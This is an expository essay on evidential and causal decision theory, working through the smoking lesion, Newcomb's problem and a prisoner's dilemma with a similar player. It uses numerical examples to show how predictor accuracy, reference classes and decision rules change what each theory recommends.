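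Jeffrey doubts that this smoker faces a decision. If her genes fix her chance of continuing at 0.9 or 0.5, she cannot choose to make quitting certain, and he thinks she is finding out how her mind is already made up. His conclusion follows if 0.9 is her own fixed chance of continuing, however she deliberates. But if 0.9 is only the share of carriers who continue, some carriers who quit may have done so because they thought it through, and she still has reason to deliberate.

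### Ratifiability

In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey proposed handling these cases differently, by requiring that an act be ratifiable, or "optimal if chosen", as Skyrms puts it. To apply this test, the decider needs a model with separate variables for her decision and her act.

Suppose people in the original population decide according to whether they have the strong desire, and occasionally fail to carry out a decision for reasons unrelated to the lesion. If the decider supposes she has decided to smoke, her chance of cancer is 47% whatever she then does. Smoking is worth −37 and abstaining −47, so smoking is ratifiable. If she supposes she has decided to abstain, her chance of cancer is 12% whatever she then does. Smoking is worth −2 and abstaining −12, so abstaining is not ratifiable. She gets this result without knowing whether she has the strong desire, which is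 an advantage over the tickle defence.

Whether abstaining is ratifiable still depends on how people fail to carry out their decisions. In the example where half of the people with the lesion fail to abstain, anyone who decides to abstain but smokes anyway must have the lesion. Given a decision to abstain, smoking is then worth 10 − 80 = −70 and abstaining is worth −35, so abstaining is ratifiable after all.

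Armendt also rejects the idea that a correct choice has to be ratifiable. He discusses a problem from Eells and William Harper with three acts, in which an accurate predictor has already forecast whether the decider will do C:

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

If she supposes that she has decided on A, she should think the forecast was probably "not C", and B looks better. If she supposes that she has decided on C, she should think the forecast was probably "C", and A looks better. Only B is ratifiable. CDT recommends B if her credence that the forecast was "C" is below 1/3, C if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A if it is above 1/2. EDT recommends C, which is worth nearly 4 given that she does it, compared with nearly 3 for B and just over 1 for A.

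Eells and Harper think that B is the correct choice. Armendt thinks that a decider who starts with a credence of, say, 0.6 that the forecast was "C" should do A. Jeffrey himself accepted that ratifiability fails in some cases. For an evidentialist, the example shows that the test substantially changes the theory, because it rules out the act with the highest conditional expected utility and selects another.

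### The course of deliberation

Eells also asked what a decider learns while she deliberates. In the version of his account that *Metatickles and Ratificationism* describes, a fully rational person first calculates the value of each act and tentatively inclines towards one. If she monitors her own thinking, she learns of this inclination and can take it into account when she calculates again. Jeffrey similarly thought that a person acts on the credences and desires she has at the end of deliberation, by which time she should learn nothing new about the state of the world from her act.

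Skyrms tested this idea by modelling deliberation as a process in time. His model and Huttegger's alternative concern Newcomb's problem, but both also apply to the lesion. Let x be the decider's credence that she will smoke. Under Skyrms's rule, x rises when smoking has the higher conditional expected utility and falls when abstaining does. If her probability of cancer stays at 47% if she smokes and 12% if she abstains, x falls to zero. Eells expected the gap between these probabilities to shrink as she learned about her own attitudes, so Skyrms let it shrink to zero as x approached 0 or 1.

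Suppose the difference is 35 percentage points when x is 50% and follows the curve 1.4 × x × (1 − x). Smoking looks better when the difference is below 10 points, which means x is below about 8% or above about 92%. A decider who starts at 50% finds abstaining better, so x falls. She stops at about 8%, where the two acts have the same value, because if x fell any further, smoking would look better and x would rise again. She is left about 92% sure that she will abstain but unable to settle on it. Only someone who starts above about 92% becomes certain that she will smoke. Eells and Jeffrey had assumed that deliberation would lead to agreement with CDT, but in this model it often doesn't.

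Eells answered by adding a sense of urgency, which makes the decider avoid indecision as time runs out. Huttegger objects that how much someone hurries is not part of EDT. He thinks the mistake is tying the difference between the probabilities to x. In his model, the probabilities given each act are separate variables that keep moving towards each other for as long as they differ, even when the two acts have the same value. If the difference starts at 35 points and shrinks by a tenth in each round of thought, it drops below 10 points after 12 rounds. The decider may lean towards abstaining until then, but afterwards smoking looks better and she becomes certain that she will smoke.

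Huttegger asks why a rational person would stop thinking just because two acts had come out equal, when there was still something to learn. He also points out that Skyrms's stalemate is fragile, because if the two probabilities move slightly closer together, the acts are no longer equal and deliberation starts again. This is a good criticism of the stalemate, but the agreement with CDT comes from assuming that the difference between the probabilities shrinks far enough. In the lesion problem, that would happen only if thinking revealed whether the decider had the strong desire, and no rule about how probabilities move can guarantee that.

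Huttegger accepts that deliberation doesn't always reach that point. It may cycle without settling, or the decider may believe that hidden factors influence her choice. He says that a person acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule that she regards as correct. In his view, EDT and CDT disagree only when she expects not to act with integrity. He adds that a follower of CDT who believed in hidden influences would also be in an uncomfortable position, since she would recommend the right act to herself without believing that her reasons led her to choose it. But at least her recommendation would not depend on how much she had learned about herself.

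### A population that follows EDT

The percentages in the original problem come from other people, and they would change if everyone followed EDT. Suppose that smoking is worth 10 to everyone and that they all use the figures of 47% and 12%. Then they all abstain, so the lesion is exactly as common among abstainers as in the whole population, and 24% of them get cancer. The correlation disappears because it existed only while some people chose differently. On this argument, the decider should not have used the figures, because they describe people whose acts come about differently from hers. She would be making the same mistake as the HIV doctor who used other doctors' records without asking how they chose their patients.

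Sjölander makes part of this argument exact. His model has an equation for each variable that gives its value as a function of its causes and a random term. He adds two variables to the lesion, smoking, cancer and utility: D, the decision theory a person follows, and M, her subjective model of the population. In his diagram, the lesion affects neither D nor M. If she follows EDT or CDT, D and M together determine whether she smokes. The lesion can therefore influence smoking only if some people follow neither theory.

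The argument is weaker if people want different things. Suppose smoking is worth 10 to people with the strong desire and −5 to everyone else, and they all know their own desires and follow EDT. Those with the strong desire have a 47% chance of cancer whether or not they smoke, so they smoke, while the rest have a 12% chance either way and abstain. These are the same 340 smokers and 660 non-smokers as in the original table. Smoking and cancer are still correlated, even though everyone follows EDT and no one uses the correlation to choose.

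The correlation between smoking and cancer can persist even when people use it to decide. Suppose smoking is worth 50 to people with the strong desire and 10 to everyone else, cancer is worth −100, and everyone takes their probability of cancer to be 47% if they smoke and 12% if they don't. The first group still smokes (3 against −12) and the second abstains (−37 against −12), so the percentages stay correct. But the second group gives up a pleasure without lowering its risk of cancer, because its members have ignored what their own preferences indicate about whether they have the lesion.

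Sjölander's deciders can't differ in this way, because he defines EDT and CDT in terms of average utility in the population. He assumes that the deciders' models are correct, so a follower of EDT knows the true average utility of people who smoke and of people who don't, and a follower of CDT knows what the average would be if everyone smoked and if nobody did. He then proves that if a policymaker made everyone follow the same theory, whether EDT or CDT, they would all perform the same act, since they would be applying the same rule to the same averages.

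Sjölander admits that the assumption has a "touch of circularity" for EDT. EDT determines who smokes by comparing the average utilities of smokers and non-smokers, but those averages don't exist until it is settled who smokes. He answers that the model exists in the decider's mind before she acts and helps cause her act, and that the facts may then match the model.

They may also fail to match. In the population where smoking is worth 10 to people with the strong desire and −5 to the rest, smokers currently have an average utility of −37 and non-smokers −12. If everyone adopts EDT with a correct model of these facts, they all abstain, and their average utility is −24. Using the model changes the population it correctly described.

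Sjölander's own proposal is personal decision theory, under which each person chooses the act that would give her personally the most utility. He sees little point in distinguishing evidential from causal utility for an individual, because a fully specified person who smoked would have the same outcome whether she chose to smoke or was made to. In the example, smoking is worth 0.1 on average, so everyone would smoke under CDT, and the average utility would be −23.9. Under personal decision theory, only the 340 people with the strong desire smoke, and the average is −20.6. Sjölander proves that no theory gives a higher average, as long as people's models are correct and following a theory affects their utility only through what they do.

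However, the comparison favours Sjölander's theory, personal decision theory. A correct model for EDT contains two averages, while a correct model for personal decision theory contains everything that would happen to the decider under each act, including whether she will get cancer. A decider who knew all this would not need her act as evidence. If she has to estimate it, she must again ask what her desires indicate about the lesion. EDT as Jeffrey stated it already uses the decider's own credences and utilities, so part of what Sjölander adds is something his definition of EDT had removed.

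### An act that nobody performs

Sjölander's formula for the average utility of people who perform an act divides by the proportion who perform it, so it gives no average for smokers if everyone abstains. Suppose again that smoking is worth 10 to everyone. When nobody smokes, 24% get cancer, and EDT continues to recommend abstaining as long as people believe that more than 34% of smokers would get it. They could believe 47% or 90%, since there would be no smokers to check the figure against. If everyone smokes, 24% also get cancer, and EDT continues to recommend smoking as long as people believe that more than 14% of those who abstained would get it. Either habit could therefore persist, because there would be no cases to test the belief that supports it.

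The tickle defence has the same gap, because nobody in the original table has the strong desire and abstains. The 47% chance of cancer for such a person is an inference from causal assumptions. Jeffrey and Huttegger fill such gaps by continuity, using the value that a conditional probability approaches as the act becomes rarer, and there are other remedies for acts of probability zero. But that value depends on why some people with the strong desire abstain. If their reasons are unrelated to the lesion, 47% of them will get cancer, however few they are. If abstaining is three times as common among people with the strong desire who don't have the lesion as among those who do, the figure is 29%, and EDT recommends abstaining. So even a decider who knows exactly what she wants needs an opinion about what would lead someone with her desires to act against them.

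## Newcomb's problem: what a predictor's accuracy leaves open

In Newcomb's problem, the decider's act is evidence about money because someone has tried to predict it, whereas in the smoking lesion problem her act is evidence about her health because a lesion influences what people want. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. She knows all this, and that the predictor is usually right.

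| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, recall that Newcomb would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is in the opaque box and the other box adds $1,000. Most writers say that EDT recommends taking one. But EDT needs the probability of each prediction given each act, and the problem usually specifies only the predictor's accuracy.

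### Two meanings of "90% accurate"

Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate. This may mean that it was right about 90% of the people who took one box and 90% of the people who took both, which we can call accuracy by choice. If 200 people in 1,000 take one box, the numbers are:

| | Predicted one | Predicted both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Took both | 80 | 720 | 800 |
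| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Dividing each cell by its row total gives EDT its probabilities:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

The phrase may instead mean that 90% of the one-box predictions and 90% of the two-box predictions come true, which we can call accuracy by prediction. Suppose the predictor expects one-boxing only once in 10,000 cases. Among 100,000 people, the numbers are:

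| | Predicted one | Predicted both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one | 9 | 9,999 | 10,008 |
| Took both | 1 | 89,991 | 89,992 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

V(one box) = (9 / 10,008) × 1,000,000 ≈ 899

V(both boxes) = 1,000 + (1 / 89,992) × 1,000,000 ≈ 1,011

EDT now recommends taking both boxes. The predictor is right in 90% of all cases in both tables, but in the second it correctly predicted the choice of only 9 of the 10,008 people who took one box.

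A joint distribution over two choices and two predictions has four probabilities that add up to 1, so it takes three numbers to fix it. Accuracy by choice supplies two, and the third is how common one-boxing is, which EDT doesn't need. Accuracy by prediction also supplies two, but then the third is how often the predictor expects one-boxing, and EDT can't do without it. If q is that frequency,

P(predicted one | takes one) = 0.9q / (0.9q + 0.1(1 − q))

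The usual story does not give q. It often doesn't say which kind of accuracy it means either.

The missing number changes EDT's recommendation only when the predictor predicts one of the two choices in fewer than about 1 in 8,900 cases. If it predicts one-boxing in 1 in 1,000 cases, one-boxing is worth about $8,929 and two-boxing about $1,111. EDT still recommends one box, though one-boxing is now worth less than 1% of the $900,000 in the first calculation. Both kinds of accuracy can be 90% at once only if half of people take one box. So a reader who assumes both without noticing has also fixed the probability that the decider one-boxes, which is the kind of excess information Jeffrey complained about.

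The decider learns even less from knowing only that the predictor is right 90% of the time. If 90% of people take both boxes, a predictor can reach that accuracy by always predicting two-boxing. The opaque box is then always empty, so anyone who takes only that box gets nothing.

In *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975), Levi argued that Nozick's description leaves the required conditional probabilities open. Levi had proposed in a 1974 paper on indeterminate probabilities that a person who cannot settle on one distribution should keep every option that is best on some distribution she considers permissible. She may then compare the worst outcomes of the remaining options. If she regards both tables as permissible, she keeps both one-boxing and two-boxing. Comparing worst outcomes then favors two-boxing, which yields at least $1,000, while one-boxing may yield nothing.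 She could therefore take both boxes without accepting CDT.

Some later authors close the gap by stating the predictor's accuracy more carefully. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) takes it to be the probability that the predictor expected you to take one box, given that you do. In *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, Gallow describes a predictor who has already given you a sealed cheque and asks whether you will pay her £1,000. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if she expected you to pay and £1,000 if she didn't. She predicts correctly for 60% of those who pay and 60% of those who don't, so EDT values paying at £599,400 and not paying at £400,600.

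Sorting the cases by whether the prediction was correct can also lead to mistakes. One-boxing pays $1,000,000 if the prediction was correct, and two-boxing pays $1,001,000 if it was wrong. Someone who uses the overall figure of 90% for both acts will calculate expected values of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, even for the second table. But in that table, the chance that the prediction was correct is about 0.09% given one-boxing and 99.999% given two-boxing. *The Dr. Psycho Paradox and Newcomb's Problem* analyzes a similar case with an apple that may be poisoned. Sorting by whether the prediction was correct gives the same expected values as sorting by whether the apple was poisoned, provided that all the conditional probabilities come from one joint distribution.

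### Wolpert and Benford's two networks

Wolpert and Benford trace the dispute to two ways of building a joint distribution over the choice y and the prediction g:

P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g | y)

P(y, g) = P(g) × P(y | g)

Each factorization corresponds to a Bayesian network with one arrow, which runs from choice to prediction in the first and from prediction to choice in the second. The first represents the view of a character called Fearful, who thinks that the predictor sets P(g | y) and that he sets only P(y). If the predictor is accurate, Fearful should set his probability of one-boxing to 1. The second represents the view of Realist, who thinks that the predictor sets P(g) and that he sets P(y | g). Since Realist doesn't know the prediction, he must take one box with the same probability whatever the prediction was. His expected payoff is highest if he always takes both.

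They then prove that the two characters can't both be right about what they control. Suppose accuracy by choice is 90% and Realist tries to take one box with probability 0.75, whatever the prediction. The joint probabilities are then 0.675 for taking one box as predicted, 0.075 for taking one against the prediction, 0.225 for taking both as predicted and 0.025 for taking both against the prediction. He therefore takes one box with probability 0.675 / 0.7 ≈ 0.96 if the predictor expected it and 0.075 / 0.3 = 0.25 if it didn't, rather than 0.75 in both cases. For any accuracy above one half, these two probabilities are equal only if he is certain to take one box or certain to take both.

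Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question has no answer until someone specifies which game the decider is playing. They also say that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant and that their solution needs no concept of causation. The mathematics is the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice. In that version, Fearful worries that the predictor can see his choice, while Realist believes he can hide it.

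It is true that the two characters' assumptions clash at almost any level of accuracy. But accuracy still matters to EDT. If accuracy by choice is a, one-boxing is better when

1,000,000a > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − a)

which means that a is above 0.5005.

A more serious problem with the diagnosis is that a follower of CDT can accept every number in the first table above and still take both boxes. Any joint distribution, including the one in that table, can be written in either form. The clash comes from Realist's further assumption that his choice and the prediction are independent, which a follower of CDT need not share. Since the predictor expects one-boxing in 26% of cases, she values one-boxing at $260,000 and two-boxing at $261,000, so she takes both boxes. A follower of EDT who accepts the same table takes only one. The dispute between CDT and EDT is therefore about the decision rule as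 well as the model.

A later defence of the diagnosis adds that Newcomb's original wording lacks causal information, so it does not determine a single probability structure. The defence relies on the fact that P(g | y) equals P(g) exactly when P(y | g) equals P(y). Two-boxers think the choice is causally independent of the prediction, so they are supposed to accept the second equation. One-boxers think the prediction is accurate, so they must reject the first. On this view, the dilemma comes from accepting both assumptions at once, and supplying the missing causal information removes it.

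The wording leaves the probabilities open, as the two tables show. But the proof assumes that if two things do not influence each other, neither is evidence about the other. The smoking lesion is a counterexample, because smoking and cancer are correlated through a common cause. Gallow's predictor scanned the decider's brain years earlier, and her brain state then could be a common cause of her act and the prediction. James Joyce includes a similar structure in his definition of Newcomb's problem. As Gallow explains, each act has a corresponding earlier brain state, the decider is certain that she will perform an act if and only if she was in the corresponding state, and the prediction is correlated with that state. This structure supplies the causal information, and EDT and CDT still disagree.

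Huw Price and Yang Liu, whose essay Gallow also reviews, defend Fearful's arrow from choice to prediction. They argue that a decider should regard her choice as causing the earlier prediction, because facts about causation depend on facts about rational choice. On their view, if one-boxing is a good way to get the million, it causes the million to be there, so EDT and CDT both recommend one-boxing. This is a large revision to the ordinary idea of a cause, and EDT gives the same advice without it.

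### From a track record to one's own case

Even when a version of the problem specifies the kind of accuracy, the figure describes people other than the decider. Henry Kyburg, whose *Acts and Conditional Probabilities* (1980) cites Levi's paper, held that probabilities should rest on known frequencies in a suitable reference class. On that view, the decider can't get a probability from "90% accurate" until she knows which people the figure covers and whether she belongs in that group.

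The number of people who made each choice also matters. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor has been right on all 100 observed occasions. With no errors, accuracy by choice and accuracy by prediction are the same, as long as both choices occurred. But suppose 99 people took both boxes and only one took the opaque box alone. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a chance from a few trials by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. The chance that the predictor expected one-boxing is then 2/3 if the decider takes one box and 1/101 if she takes both. That makes one-boxing worth about $667,000 and two-boxing about $10,900. A single case of one-boxing is enough for EDT to recommend it here because a million dollars is so much more than a thousand.

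A predictor's overall accuracy may not apply to a particular decider. Suppose the predictor works by looking up what people have written about Newcomb's problem. Of 1,000 people, 800 have published an opinion and act on it, and the predictor is always right about them. It tosses a coin for the other 200. Half of each group takes one box. The predictor is then right about 450 of the 500 one-boxers and 450 of the 500 two-boxers, so it is 90% accurate for each choice. A decider who has never written about the problem should compare herself with the 200. Her expected payoff is $500,000 from one-boxing and $501,000 from two-boxing, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

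She therefore needs some idea of how the predictor works. *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test* asks whether we would treat a record of 1,000 correct predictions the same way if it belonged to a local PhD student. The student might be a good psychologist, in which case the record should carry over to people with similar psychology. If we can't think of any way the student could have done it, it is harder to say who else the record covers.

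*Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) distinguishes a predictor who foresees the choice from one who makes her forecasts come true by interfering with it. A predictor who made 90% of people do what she had forecast would be accurate by prediction. If she forecast two-boxing for nearly everyone, her results could look like those in the second table. According to the paper, examples with common causes, such as genetically influenced choices, are equivalent to problems with an interfering predictor. The paper also argues that causal and "epistemic" decision theories, suitably qualified, disagree only when the predictor foresees the choice rather than interfering with it.

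The decider's knowledge of the predictor's evidence also matters. If she is one of the 800 and remembers publishing a defence of one-boxing, she can already be confident that the million is there. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. José Luis Bermúdez, another contributor to the collection, thinks that all realistic cases are like this, because information about the prediction is readily available and people can get it before they choose. Gallow connects this argument with the tickle defence and finds it surprising at first, since Calvinists seem to face a real problem of this kind whenever they resist temptation. They believe that resisting is evidence that God has already chosen them for heaven. It is hard to see how a Calvinist could find out beforehand whether God has done so, so Bermúdez's argument seems to depend on what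 evidence the predictor used and whether the decider has access to it.

She may also think that she is an exception. Reuben Stern suggests that a person who thinks she should keep her money should also think that her choice may be unpredictable. If so, EDT tells her to keep it. But she would have to be very confident that she is unpredictable. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate about predictable people, whichever choice they make, and no better than a coin toss about unpredictable ones. If u is her credence that she is unpredictable, her estimate of its accuracy in her own case is 0.9 − 0.4u. This falls below 0.5005 only if u is above 99.8%. Stern thinks that EDT and CDT disagree mainly about the nature of choice. Gallow replies that predictability matters only to followers of EDT, since CDT recommends keeping the money either way.

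### A variable for the decision rule

If the predictor studies how people decide, a model of the problem should include how the decider decides. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) do this in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* by giving the decider's decision rule its own variable. They think this is especially relevant to AI systems because other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's code.

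Their graph for Newcomb's problem has two levels. The lower level contains the decision, the prediction and the utility, with arrows from the decision and the prediction to the utility. The upper level contains a "mechanism" variable for each of these, which sets how that variable depends on its direct causes. An arrow runs from the decision's mechanism, which is the decision rule, to the prediction's mechanism, so the decision and the prediction can be correlated without an arrow from the decision back to the earlier prediction.

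A follower of EDT conditions on her decision, which gives her information about her rule, and so about the prediction and the money. CDT cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the decision carries no information about the rule or the prediction. Functional decision theory, which tells a decider to choose how every instance of her decision procedure should behave, intervenes on the rule. In this problem, changing the rule changes both the decision and the prediction, so the theory recommends one-boxing.

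With the extra variable, a predictor can be accurate about rules without being equally accurate about acts. Suppose everyone has either a one-boxing rule or a two-boxing rule and acts on it 90% of the time, and the predictor identifies the rule correctly 90% of the time. If the rules are equally common, the chance that the predictor expected one-boxing is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for a person who takes one box and 0.18 for a person who takes both. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000. If only one person in 100 has the one-boxing rule, most people who take one box have the two-boxing rule and failed to act on it. The values fall to about $167,000 and $102,000, even though the predictor still identifies rules correctly 90% of the time.

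What EDT recommends also depends on how well the decider knows her own rule. If she were certain that it was the one-boxing rule, the chance that the million is there would be 90% whatever she did. Two-boxing would be worth $901,000 and one-boxing $900,000, so under EDT she should break her rule. If she thinks there is even a one in 5,000 chance that she has the two-boxing rule, taking both boxes is enough evidence of it to make one-boxing better again. MacDermott and colleagues also describe "updateless" EDT, which conditions on the rule instead of the act. With the same figures, the one-boxing rule is then worth $900,100 and the two-boxing rule $100,900.

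Separating a decider's rule from her act helps to state some problems consistently. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the decider sees whether the million is there before she chooses. Suppose her rule is to take both boxes if the million is there and only one if it is missing. If the predictor fills the box exactly when it expects her to take one box, it will always be wrong about her, so it cannot be 99% accurate for every possible decider. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating accurate predictions as depending on a person's rule. The predictor can then forecast what she would do on seeing the million, and fill the box if she would take only that one.

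In this version, EDT recommends taking both boxes to a decider who sees the million, because her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, her expected payoff before the boxes appear is about $11,000. Someone whose rule is to take only the million-dollar box when it is full can expect $990,010.

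### Learning from similar agents

MacDermott and colleagues claim that a model for EDT is easier to obtain than one for CDT. A follower of CDT needs to know the effects of each act. In principle, she could find out by assigning acts at random to similar agents, provided the predictor could not foresee the assignments. A follower of EDT needs only to observe similar agents in the same problem and record what they saw, chose and received.

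Such a record would solve the difficulty raised at the start of this section. It sorts people by choice and includes their winnings, so the decider doesn't have to interpret an accuracy figure. MacDermott and colleagues' description of Newcomb's problem gives her less information. They say that the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases, and infer a 99% chance of the million if she one-boxes. But if 99% of the people in those cases took both boxes, a predictor that always predicted two-boxing would have been right just as often.

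In Newcomb's problem, CDT requires less information than EDT. If a decider knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes, she knows that taking both will get her $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. She doesn't need an experiment or a probability for the prediction. EDT compares better when the effects of an act are unknown, as they may be with a new drug, but to use it she still has to judge whether her own choice is like the choices in the records.

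It is difficult to say which people count as "similar" to the decider. In the example of the published opinions, observing all 1,000 people gives a probability of 0.9, and observing the 200 who hadn't written anything gives 0.5. The decider can choose between these groups only if she already has an opinion about how the predictor works. She could try to avoid the choice by playing many rounds herself, but then she would have to learn from her own past acts, which is a separate problem.

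A comment on *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* suggests, for a related problem, that a decider should count only data from people who use the same decision procedure as she does, because her procedure screens off what everyone else does. If those people all take one box, she has no data on taking both and can't compare the options. If some of them slip and take both, she can. In the example with two rules, the predictor expected one-boxing from 90% of the people with the one-boxing rule, whether or not they slipped, so data from them alone would lead her to take both boxes. Data from everyone would lead her to take one box when the two rules are equally common. She therefore has to decide whether people with a different rule count as similar before she can learn from similar agents, and in this example that decision determines which option she should choose under EDT.

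## A prisoner's dilemma with a similar player: estimating the correlation between two choices

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other's choice. The decider's payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 5 | 1 |

The other player's payoffs mirror hers. She gets more by defecting, whatever he does, so CDT recommends defecting. But if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. The case resembles Newcomb's problem, with the other player in place of the predictor. If he is similar to her, her choice is evidence about his.

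Let p be the probability that he cooperates if she does, and q the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Then

V(cooperate) = 3p

V(defect) = 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

EDT recommends cooperating when 3p > 1 + 4q. If he is equally likely to match her whichever act she chooses, q is 1 − p and the threshold is p = 5/7, or about 0.714. At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At p = 0.7, cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting 2.2.

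More generally, p has to exceed q by more than (1 + q)/3, which is at least a third. Other payoffs can make the requirement much weaker. If cooperating gave the other player a million dollars and defecting gave the decider a thousand, a difference of just over 0.001 would be enough.

The story of the two prisoners doesn't specify p or q. *A Case for Cooperation*, an online analysis, starts with clones and then moves on to players whose strategies have "some known correlation", but nobody knows the correlation for most pairs of people.

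### Copies, colleagues and strangers

In the easiest case, the decider and the other player are copies of the same deterministic computer program with identical inputs. They must make the same choice, so p is 1 and q is 0. Cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

If there is even a small chance of error, p and q depend on the decider's credence that the program cooperates. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of a fault that reverses its choice. If her credence is 0.5, p is about 0.98 and q about 0.02, so EDT still recommends cooperating. But if she is 99.9% sure that the program defects, her own cooperation would most likely come from a fault, just as most one-boxing did when few people had a one-boxing rule. Then p is only about 0.10 and q about 0.01. Cooperating is worth about 0.30 and defecting 1.04, so EDT recommends defecting.

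With people, she might start from how often similar pairs have made the same choice. In these invented records, 1,000 pairs of nurses and 1,000 pairs of teachers have played the game:

| | Both cooperated | One cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 10 | 180 | 810 |
| Teachers | 410 | 180 | 410 |

Partners in both groups made the same choice 82% of the time. Among the nurses, 200 cooperated, and 20 of them had a partner who cooperated. Of the 1,800 who defected, 180 had a partner who cooperated. So p and q are both 0.1, and a nurse can't learn anything about her partner's choice from her own. Nurses match their partners so often only because most nurses defect. Among the teachers, p is 0.82 and q is 0.18. Cooperating is worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72, so under EDT it seems that teachers should cooperate.

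Suppose that half of the pairs of teachers came from a school where 90% of the staff cooperate, and half from a school where 10% do. Within each school, the partners chose independently. These assumptions produce exactly the teachers' row in the table. A teacher who knows which school she and her partner work at should therefore set both p and q to 0.9, or both to 0.1. Defecting is better either way, by 4.6 to 2.7 at 0.9 and by 1.4 to 0.3 at 0.1. Knowing the school screens off her choice from her partner's, just as knowing the smoker's desires screened off smoking from the lesion.

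The same applies to much of what people mean by calling two players similar. The players may share a language, a profession and a set of moral rules, and both may know how people with that background usually behave. They could then have predicted their agreement before either chose.

If the decider doesn't know how people like her behave, she can treat her own choice as a sample of one. Suppose she considers every cooperation rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, and regards herself and the other player as exchangeable. Laplace's rule of succession then gives p = 2/3 and q = 1/3. Cooperating is worth 2 and defecting about 2.33, so EDT recommends defecting by a small margin. If she thinks instead that in most groups nearly everyone makes the same choice, she might have p = 3/4 and q = 1/4. Cooperating would then be worth 2.25 and defecting 2, so EDT would recommend cooperating.

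This correlation shrinks quickly as she learns about the group. With Laplace's rule, the difference between p and q is 1/(n + 3) after she has seen n other people choose. One observation reduces it from 1/3 to 1/4, which is too small for EDT to recommend cooperating.

She cannot look up beforehand how her own reasoning will come out. Suppose she thinks there is a chance s that the other player will go through the same reasoning and reach the same conclusion, whatever it is. Otherwise, she thinks he is equally likely to cooperate or defect, whichever she chooses. Then p = s + 0.5(1 − s) and q = 0.5(1 − s), and EDT recommends cooperating if s is above 3/7, or about 43%. That seems high for two people who once took the same course, but it might be reasonable for two friends who have argued about decision theory for years and usually get stuck at the same places.

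Knowing more about how he reasons can remove the correlation. Suppose she knows that he follows EDT and that his own values of p and q are 0.9 and 0.1. She can then work out that he will cooperate, so her choice is no longer evidence about his. For her, p and q are both 1, and she should defect for 5 instead of cooperating for 3. But if he knows as much about her, he can work out what she will do, and he should defect too. Her prediction that he would cooperate was then wrong, so neither player's probabilities can be settled without settling the other's.

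### Spohn's dependency equilibria

Spohn responds by looking for a joint distribution over both players' acts that would make sense for both of them. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), he uses this idea to defend cooperation as a rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), he gives a shorter account and says that he had put the idea aside 24 years earlier because he doubted that it made sense.

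Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently and each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, in which both players defect. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium allows the two choices to be correlated. In effect, someone draws a pair of acts from an agreed distribution and tells each player only his or her own act, and neither player can gain by doing something else. Correlated equilibrium doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who considers defecting keeps the same beliefs about the other player, so defecting always looks better.

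Spohn changes the comparison. A joint distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act that has a positive probability has the highest expected utility *conditional on that act*, for both players. With the payoffs used here, this is one:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 5/14 | 2/14 |
| She defects | 2/14 | 5/14 |

Each row total is 1/2, so p is 5/7 and q is 2/7. Cooperating is worth 3 × 5/7 = 15/7, and defecting is worth 1 + 4 × 2/7 = 15/7. The same holds for the other player, so neither player has an act that looks better than those the distribution gives positive probability. These are also the numbers at the threshold calculated earlier.

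There are infinitely many others. If c is the probability that each player cooperates, and c is between 0 and 1, a symmetric distribution with

p = (1 + 3c) / (3 + c) and q = 2c / (3 + c)

is also a dependency equilibrium. The expected payoff rises from just above 1 when c is near 0 to just below 3 when c is near 1. None of these distributions gives EDT a reason to prefer either act, since the two acts must have the same value for both to be possible.

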